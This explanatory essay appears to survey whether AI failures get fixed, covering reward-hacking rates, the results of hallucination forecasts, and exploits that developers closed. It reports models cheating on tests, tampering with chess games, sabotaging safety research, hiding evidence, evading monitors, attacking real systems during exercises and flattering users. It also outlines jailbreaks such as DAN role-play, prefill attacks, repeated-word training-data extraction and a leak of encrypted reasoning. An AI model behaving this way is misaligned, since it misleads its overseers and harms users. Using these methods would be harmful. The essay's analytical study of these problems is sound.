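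METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated at some point in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

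o3 cheated even though it understood what people wanted, whereas the boat-racing agent had no notion of what a race was. The boat-racing agent's failure therefore looked like a lack of understanding. Clark and Amodei's hope for a "common sense" reward fits that diagnosis, and so does the wider hope that reward hacking would fade as models became more capable. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

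METR concluded that the problem "may not be easy to solve", since developers had a commercial reason to fix it and hadn't. It acknowledged that more training to follow instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough, but gave no date for either possibility.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that hard-coding, meaning code that simply returns the answers the tests expect, had fallen by an average of 67% in Claude Opus 4 and 69% in Claude Sonnet 4, compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7. These are the rates behind the claim, after a later correction:

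| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating-prone problems, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

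A plain average of the six reductions is 59% for Opus 4 and 65% for Sonnet 4, a little below the headline figures. The improvement was large either way, but its size depends on how cheating is measured. On the cheating-prone problems, Opus 4's rate fell by four-fifths when measured by the classifier and by less than half when measured by the hidden tests. Hidden tests also fail code that is wrong but doesn't cheat, which may explain the gap. The classifier may also have missed some of the newer models' cheats.

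Anthropic first reported Opus 4's reward hacking rate on impossible tasks with the extra instruction as 5%, then corrected it to 19%. The surrounding text still says the instruction reduced the rate ninefold, but the corrected table shows a 2.7-fold reduction. The text also still describes Opus 4 as easier to steer than Sonnet 4, though Sonnet 4 now has the better figure.

A model can't pass an impossible task honestly, so testers need less judgement to spot a cheat. In one of Anthropic's impossible tasks, the model had to write a function that computes integrals, and one test expected 0.1526 where the right answer was about 0.8427. Without the extra instruction, Opus 4 wrote correct code, then added a special case to produce the wrong number and disclosed this in a note. With the instruction, it told the user that the test was wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes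 ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark based on the same principle, in which the tests contradict the written task.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a chess experiment that also left models no realistic way to succeed honestly. Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they can't beat. o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36%. The newer model cheated more, which is evidence against the idea that greater capability alone reduces the problem. These figures are weak evidence about everyday work, though, because most users don't set tasks that can be passed only by cheating.

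Anthropic's models have continued to improve on such tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, against 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%. If the problems resemble those of 2025, the rate without that instruction has halved in the little over a year since Sonnet 3.7. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.

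### From cheating to sabotage

Cheating on tests is a more serious problem if it leads to other misbehaviour, and in late 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether it does. According to The Decoder, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on the study, lists sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues.

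Anthropic reduced this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method known as inoculation prompting. One explanation is that a model learns to disregard its developers when it is rewarded for cheating against their orders, but not when they have permitted it. The Decoder also reports that strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. Such an instruction may therefore do harm during training if the training still rewards cheating, even if it helps once the model is finished.

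Inoculation prompting limits the consequences of reward hacking but does not stop it. The researchers also supplied the hints, so the experiment shows what learned cheating can lead to, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Rates at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. Its reward hacking test puts agents through 25 private scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with rates from the same test given in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

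| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

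Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported the results for TechRadar under the line "The end of reward hacking?" The question is at most an implied prediction. The range across companies suggests that developers can do a great deal about the problem, and Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But 25 scenarios are too few to measure these rates precisely. The range of uncertainty for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios might still, at 95% confidence, cheat in up to 11% of similar situations.

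Finding no cheating on one test has also not ruled it out on others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reported cheating rates of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.6, the next model in the Opus line, cheated on 45.0% of Anthropic's impossible coding problems.

### Closed loopholes and new ones

Developers can close a particular loophole completely. Many coding tests use real bugs from public projects, and sometimes the model can find the human programmer's fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a 2025 blog post reporting that Claude 4 had cheated on SWE-bench, a test built from such bugs, by finding the fix in later changes to the project. Removing those changes from the model's copy would close the loophole. But that would fix only this exploit, because a model that has learned to look for the answer can still look elsewhere.

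Some researchers now look for such loopholes systematically. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built a tool that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for them. This could let developers fix many loopholes before a model finds them, though a list drawn from past incidents may not cover new kinds of flaws.

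A lower rate on a fixed test, such as Anthropic's 67%, is a mitigation, because it means the model cheats less often in situations like those tested. That rate can keep falling while people give models longer and harder work, and the evidence on such work is less encouraging. *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable models had a smaller "reward hacking gap", its measure of cheating that validation scores alone don't reveal. But the worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so many long tasks went well.

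Cheating can also change form. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Stricter instructions cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. The remaining cheats shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the computers that ran the test.

Agents can also pick up cheating from teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted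 cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no record of earlier work (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record). Gray Swan's rates may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave in a team.

More serious cases came from cybersecurity exercises in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude models had attacked real companies' systems during tests that should have had no internet access. It partly blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which is similar to reward hacking but not quite the same. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Progress isn't uniform across companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model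 took such actions more often than two of its predecessors. Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance", as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had predicted ten years earlier.

### What a falling rate can hide

Developers often use a second model, called a monitor, to read attempts and mark suspected cheats, and then train against the cheats it finds. In the invented bug-fixing example, suppose that 1% of attempts cheat at first, and that nine in ten of those cheats are blatant and the rest are subtle. The monitor discards every blatant cheat and misses every subtle one, so measured cheating drops to zero in the first round and stays there. If subtle cheats also pass the tests 90% of the time, they make up 87% of all attempts by the eighth round.

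METR warned in 2025 that models trained hard against a monitor can learn to evade it, as some had in early experiments. It preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes and then repair the scoring program so that the cheat no longer raises the score. METR also checked two of its own detection methods on a set of runs by an older Claude model. The monitor caught four cheats, and a search for suspiciously high scores caught three. Together they found five different cheats, and there may have been others that both missed.

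Auditors can disagree by far more than this. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passing runs when models had no special instructions, and notes that NIST had found it in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, an established cybersecurity test. The figures cover different models, and the first is a share of successes while the second is a share of all records. Even so, a hundredfold difference is hard to attribute to the models alone.

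A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Such a model would look honest wherever it expected a check for cheating. Some agents have also hidden what they did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a test by METR in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

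Still, the improvement seems real. Cheating rates have also fallen on impossible tasks, where cheating is harder to hide because any pass is suspect. Blatant cheating by the best models has probably become much rarer, but nobody has a good estimate of how common subtle cheating is. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to rely less on human or AI judges by planting loopholes in ordinary computer tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but a model may still find others.

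## The prediction that hallucination would be gone by 2025

Two well-known executives put dates on their forecasts about hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. Hallucination is a useful comparison with jailbreaks and prompt injection because it happens without an attacker. Halving a model's error rate roughly halves the errors an ordinary user sees, but an attacker whose success rate halves can try twice as often.

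### Two forecasts from June 2023

Sam Altman made the first forecast at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi on 8 June 2023 (Kumar, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Ganesh Bagler, a professor there who had used AI to invent recipes, asked about hallucinations that end up in a recipe. Altman expected to get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and added that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*). That put the deadline between December 2024 and June 2025.

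Basheer (2023), in *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman*, gives a much stronger version of Altman's answer: "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." This is probably condensed from the answer O'Brien quotes, since O'Brien's quotation is longer and comes with the question that prompted it. Altman had been more cautious about prompt injection a few weeks earlier.

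Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, went further that month, writing on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and that the scientist Gary Marcus said he had already offered to bet $25,000 and had no reply. Marcus later wrote that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still makes mistakes 20% of the time. Whether the prediction came true depends heavily on this definition, which comes only from Marcus, who wanted to bet against Suleyman.

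Crovitz, whose company NewsGuard sells reliability ratings to AI developers, predicted that in 2024 models would begin to stop making things up. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024) attributed the forecast in its title to a former Google AI researcher.

### Was the problem inherent?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable". Bender argued that a language model only produces likely strings of words, so when one is true, "that is by chance". Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, also thought that a system designed to predict the next word would sometimes be wrong, but did not say the error rate had to stay high. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in January 2024 that there was "no quick fix", as Fortune (2024) reported.

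*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. They count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as a hallucination. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would presumably still hallucinate by that definition.

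That program comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech that rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable. The mathematician Atsushi Suzuki raises a different objection in a talk titled *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Both objections seem right. The proof shows that every model will fail on some input, but it doesn't show how often people will type such an input.

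### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. A model first learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as the model improves, but no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

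This bound applies only to a model that has just finished the first stage of training. Developers then train it further, partly to make it more truthful, and could in principle teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores better on average by guessing, since a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point.

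A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

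In this invented example, a model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It is certain of 600 answers, 60% sure of 200 and 10% sure of the other 200, and its confidence is accurate. The table compares three strategies.

| Questions the model answers | False answers | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 260 | 740 | 480 | −1,600 |
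| The 800 it is at least 60% sure of | 80 | 720 | 640 | 0 |
| The 600 it is certain of | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

When false statements carry no penalty, the model that makes 260 of them gets the top score. Training on that score teaches models to guess, much as it teaches reward hacking, although a model that guesses is at least attempting the task.

Two of OpenAI's models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of one point per error, it scores −51 and the newer one scores −4.

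The arithmetic is correct, but it's less clear that benchmarks are the main reason models still hallucinate. OpenAI cut the error rate by about two-thirds between these two models while leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so developers evidently can train models to abstain if they accept a slightly lower accuracy score. Human raters may also contribute to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, which would reward bluffing even if every benchmark penalised it.

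Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Search is also little help with a question such as how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". One model without a reasoning step wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

### Error rates up to late 2026

No single test covers the whole period from June 2023. The most useful series of results for the last year comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which asks models difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model's net score rises by one point for each right answer, falls by one for each wrong answer and stays the same when the model declines to answer.

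When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, its *AA-Omniscience* reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of only 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that just four of 40 models scored above zero. By about September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 on the original test, according to Artificial Analysis. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised test with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it did not inflate the improvement.

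The company's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It measures how often a model answers wrongly out of the questions it doesn't get right, and not out of all questions. The lowest rate fell from 26–28% at launch to 17% in about April 2026 and 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, in November. But in September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly everything. For two leading models, the published figures imply roughly these results on the revised test:

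| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | "Hallucination rate" | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 knows more, but makes more than four times as many false statements. Greater knowledge and greater honesty about ignorance are separate improvements, and a company can choose how much of each to aim for. (Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate that is close to Argon's on the company's own page.)

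These questions test what a model remembers. Other measurements from 2026 vary widely with the task, including those that allowed web search:

| Task | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Summarising a text supplied to the model | 3.3–7% for three models |
| First Page Sage's study, with web retrieval and extended reasoning | 8.6% |
| OpenAI's internal factual tests, GPT-6.1 Terra at low reasoning effort | 16.7%, down from 53.6% |
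| A February study, best model with web search on | 30.2% |

The summary figures are from Voss, and the next two are from Blake (2026), *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*. The last is from 張 (2026), *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, a Chinese-language article that also puts the reduction in hallucinations from retrieving outside documents at 30–70%. The two studies with web search differ by a factor of three and a half, most likely because they set different tasks, so neither gives a general error rate for models with search. Blake also reports that instructing a model to flag its uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. This fits the guessing account, since an instruction can't add knowledge.

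Models still get some easy questions wrong too. Humanity's First Exam, a test from Google DeepMind, measures how often a model gets an easy question right every time it is asked. The best model did so for 92.4% of the questions, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

### Harder tests and longer documents

Test designers drop questions once most models answer them correctly, which keeps published error rates high even as models improve. The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. Willison agrees with a complaint that it once meant an invention out of nothing and that people now apply it to any mistake. A 2023 rate and a 2026 rate may therefore measure different things. 張 cites a fall in the overall hallucination rate from 38% in 2021 to 8.2%, but names no test that produced both figures.

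People also ask for more. If a model gets one fact in ten wrong, a user who asks for a single fact has a 10% chance of an error. If a later model gets only one citation in fifty wrong, but the user asks for a report with 45 citations, the chance of at least one false citation is

$$1-0.98^{45}\approx 60\%,$$

assuming that the errors are independent. The newer model is five times as reliable, and its user is six times as likely to receive something false. Real reports can be far worse than this example. 張 describes a KPMG report on AI agents in which a checking company found that only five of 45 citations pointed correctly to their sources.

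Court cases show the same difficulty. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus cites an earlier count from a database of such cases, which had risen from 112 to 914 in under a year, as evidence against Suleyman's prediction. These cases are good evidence that hallucination still does harm, but the increase doesn't show that models hallucinate more, because the count also rises when more lawyers use AI and more judges check citations.

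### Altman was partly right, Suleyman wrong

Altman was right about the direction of change, though probably a little early about the date. His prediction of a "much, much better place" fits late 2026 well, but it had probably not come true by June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April, had a 75% error rate on SimpleQA and almost never declined to answer. The large improvement on that test came with GPT-5 in August.

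His other claim, that people would no longer talk about hallucinations, was wrong. In September 2025, three months after the end of his predicted range, OpenAI called the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve". In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. There is some evidence that businesses worry less about hallucinations than they did. An analysis of more than 10,000 AI failures in companies, which 張 cites, attributed under 10% of them to hallucination.

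Suleyman's forecast failed by any ordinary reading of "largely eliminated". He more or less conceded this in *Agents of action*, his outlook for 2025, which calls hallucination "still a critical blocker for widespread adoption of AI". He no longer expected to eliminate hallucinations entirely, but predicted that within a year "we won't be fussing about them as much".

Under the 20% definition that Marcus reported, whether the prediction came true depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, made errors in 3.3% of summaries, well under the limit, but on SimpleQA even gpt-5-thinking-mini exceeded it at 26%. In November 2026, two of the best models were still on opposite sides of the limit on the same questions, with Carbon at about 5% and Fable 5.1 at about 22%. Most readers of the original post would also have understood it to mean far fewer false answers than one in five.

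The sceptics' predictions were more accurate. Acemoglu was right that there was no quick fix, and Amodei was right that some rate of error would remain. Bender made the boldest claim, "This isn't fixable", which remains open because it had no deadline and only a fix could refute it. Bender also predicted that better models would still fail, probably in more obscure cases where a reader is less likely to notice, and the false citations in professional reports fit that description.

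Bettors had mostly given up on a quick solution by November 2025, when the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8%. Its traders complained that nobody had defined "fixed". Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* stood at 40% in February 2026. Its traders disagreed about whether a model that searches the web and cites its sources should count as a fix, so they could agree on every error rate in this section and still expect different resolutions.

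## Exploits that were closed and stayed closed

Forecasts that a whole kind of failure would soon end have often been wrong. Developers have a better record of keeping a smaller promise, to close a particular exploit once someone reports it. They seldom make this promise explicitly, but it's implicit in the usual practice of security researchers, who tell a company about a flaw and wait 90 days before publishing it.

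A developer can fix a flaw by changing the network itself, usually through further training, or by changing something around it, such as a filter on requests, a feature that customers can use, or the software that prepares text for the model. It seems reasonable to expect fixes outside the network to last longer, because ordinary software does what its programmer wrote, whereas nobody can fully check what a network has learned from extra training.

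### Words that GPT-3 could not repeat

In mid-January 2023 (*SolidGoldMagikarp III*), two researchers came across strings of text that made OpenAI's models behave erratically. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to other strings with evasions, odd spellings and insults.

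The trouble came from the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list before the model reads it. The list for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had 50,257 entries, including Reddit user names, fragments of online shops' code and text from game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the list from raw web text but trained the models on cleaner text, in which some of these strings hardly appeared. The models would then not have learned what to do with the tokens for those strings. Rumbelow and Watkins found 374 problematic tokens and classed about 133 of them as truly weird.

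By 14 February, about a month after the discovery, the strings no longer confused ChatGPT, though they still affected older models that OpenAI offered to developers. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a post from a couple of months later, attributes the fix to a new tokeniser in the newer models, which has about 100,000 entries and splits "SolidGoldMagikarp" into five common pieces. Rewording the prompt cannot bring the old failure back, because the network never receives that string as a single token.

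OpenAI probably didn't design the new tokeniser to remove these "glitch tokens", since the new tokeniser had some too. A search of 2,000 entries near the end of its list found three strings that the models struggled to repeat. One of them, "davidjl", had also been a glitch token in the old list.

Other developers have had the same problem. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents a systematic search for such tokens across many models. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison describes one that DeepSeek's models mistook sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. OpenAI's later tokeniser, with 200,000 entries, also has them. According to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, someone asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

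Developers could probably fix this whole class of failure by leaving uncommon strings out of the token list, as the GPT-oss post recommends, or by checking for badly trained tokens before training the final model. They may not have bothered because a chatbot that garbles an obscure word does little harm. Some failures that aren't hard to fix may therefore persist because they are unimportant.

### Repeating a word until the training data came out

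On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat a word over and over, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text. By 31 July Nasr's team had realised that some of this text came from the model's training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

To check that the model wasn't inventing plausible text, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared its output with nine terabytes of web text. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose 50 because news articles written after a large web collection was compiled never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with it, except in direct quotations.

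Researchers spent about $200 on a new attack that recovered more than ten thousand passages of ChatGPT's training data, and some of the model's output contained real contact details. ChatGPT had seemed far more private than any other model they tested under earlier attacks, but the new one made it release training data 150 times as often.

The team's summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, predicted that this exploit would be "fairly straightforward to patch", for example with a filter. It also predicted that other exploits could still use two deeper flaws: models memorise text, and they can stop responding like chatbots. Both predictions came true within months.

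Around the time of publication, OpenAI began blocking requests that contained one token repeated many times. ChatGPT also started to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its rules, as 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reported. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* described a test in which a version of GPT-3.5 still produced random text through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, though the text was not confirmed to be training data. The test suggests that OpenAI's fix protected its own service but not every service that offered the model.

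In early January 2024, about six weeks after the paper came out, engineers at Dropbox got past the filter on OpenAI's own service by repeating a two-token phrase instead of a single token. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 then reproduced parts of a program's documentation, and GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis. The longest exact match it lists for the documentation is 43 tokens, which is below Nasr and colleagues' standard but well above the 25 tokens that unrelated articles had shared. OpenAI confirmed that the leak was real. Dropbox reported the leak on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking repeated phrases too.

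Later research suggests that a fix inside the model might have covered more variants. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the failure to the special treatment that models give the first token of a text. An early layer marks that token, and certain neurons then amplify its signal. Repeated tokens can disrupt this process, and so can tokens that are similar but not identical, which a filter for exact repeats would miss. The paper also presents a correction to the network. In the paper's own tests, which are the only evidence so far, the correction greatly reduces both versions of the failure without making the model worse at other tasks.

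Neither the filter nor the correction removes the memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cites research by Cooper and colleagues, who got the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce entire copyrighted books almost word for word from a short opening.

### Role-play and half-written answers

Early ChatGPT users shared jailbreaks that asked it to play a character without rules. The best known was "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). OpenAI eventually patched many of these jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025), but users kept finding new variants. The article doesn't date the patches or explain how they worked, though developers usually respond to such jailbreaks with more training.

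The same article gives safety scores on StrongReject, a set of jailbreak tactics. The original GPT-4 scored 37%, while the later o1-mini and o3-mini scored 72–73%, so more than a quarter of attempts still succeeded even though the tactics were public. Role-play was also one of the components of the jailbreaks that FAR AI tested in July 2026, hundreds of which worked on Grok 4.5. A particular DAN prompt can therefore stop working for good while role-play still helps attackers.

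Anthropic dealt with another jailbreak technique, the prefill attack, by removing the feature it relied on. Developers who called a Claude model from their own software could write the beginning of its answer, and the model would continue from there. An attacker could use this to make it look as if the model had already begun to give harmful help. In May 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that such attacks were "sometimes effective". The first Claude 4.6 model appeared about nine months later, in February 2026, and Willison (2026) noted in August that the 4.6 models lack the feature. Anthropic may have had other reasons for removing it, but without it the attack can't work on these models, however the prompt is worded.

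Anthropic still let users write the start of the older Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, which gave researchers an indirect way to attack newer models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send developers an encrypted copy of a model's private reasoning. Models in the same family shared an encryption key, so the researchers could give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model in the family and jailbreak the weaker model into writing it out in plain text. Haiku 4.5 was the easiest model to attack, and the researchers jailbroke it by starting its answer for it.

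After the researchers reported the leak, their attacks stopped working at all three companies. The companies could have made a fix outside the models, by giving each model its own key, or changed the models themselves, by training the weaker ones to refuse. It is unclear from the researchers' statement, as Willison quotes it, which they did. Willison reported the repair only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it lasts.

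Developers of open-weight models can't remove this feature, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can write the start of its answer.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

The clearest dated promise of a quick fix was about ChatGPT flattering its users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version praised users too readily and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. On 27 April Sam Altman promised fixes, "some today and some this week", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

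Altman kept the promise. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", which is similar to reward hacking.

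OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI made the repair quickly because it still had the previous version and could restore it before working out exactly what had gone wrong. It published its early assessment of the causes on 2 May, after users had the old version back. Restoring an earlier version works only when a failure is new. If every earlier version memorises its training data, for example, a company has no version without the problem to restore.

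Withdrawing the update also didn't end GPT-4o's tendency to flatter. OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before the update. Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", but OpenAI withdrew only the latest, so if he meant "couple" literally, the restored version may have kept some of the sycophancy.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced" and said it was still testing new fixes. It then began adding sycophancy measurements to its launch process. On 1 May, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix for AI that is too eager to please.

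### Do outside fixes last longer?

The table leaves out the DAN jailbreaks and the leak of private reasoning, for which the dates or the type of fix are unclear.

| Exploit or failure | Time to a fix | What changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens in GPT-3 | About a month after discovery | New tokeniser | At least one old token still caused trouble, and new ones appeared |
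| Repeating a single token | About three months after the report | Filter on requests | A two-token variant worked within six weeks |
| Repeating a short phrase | Five days after the report | Wider filter | Researchers found a version with similar tokens in 2025, though not against this filter |
| Starting Claude's answer | About nine months after Anthropic's warning | Feature removed from newer models | Still possible on Haiku 4.5 in August 2026 |
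| Flattering GPT-4o update | Three to four days after release | Previous version restored | The update was gone, but the tendency remained |

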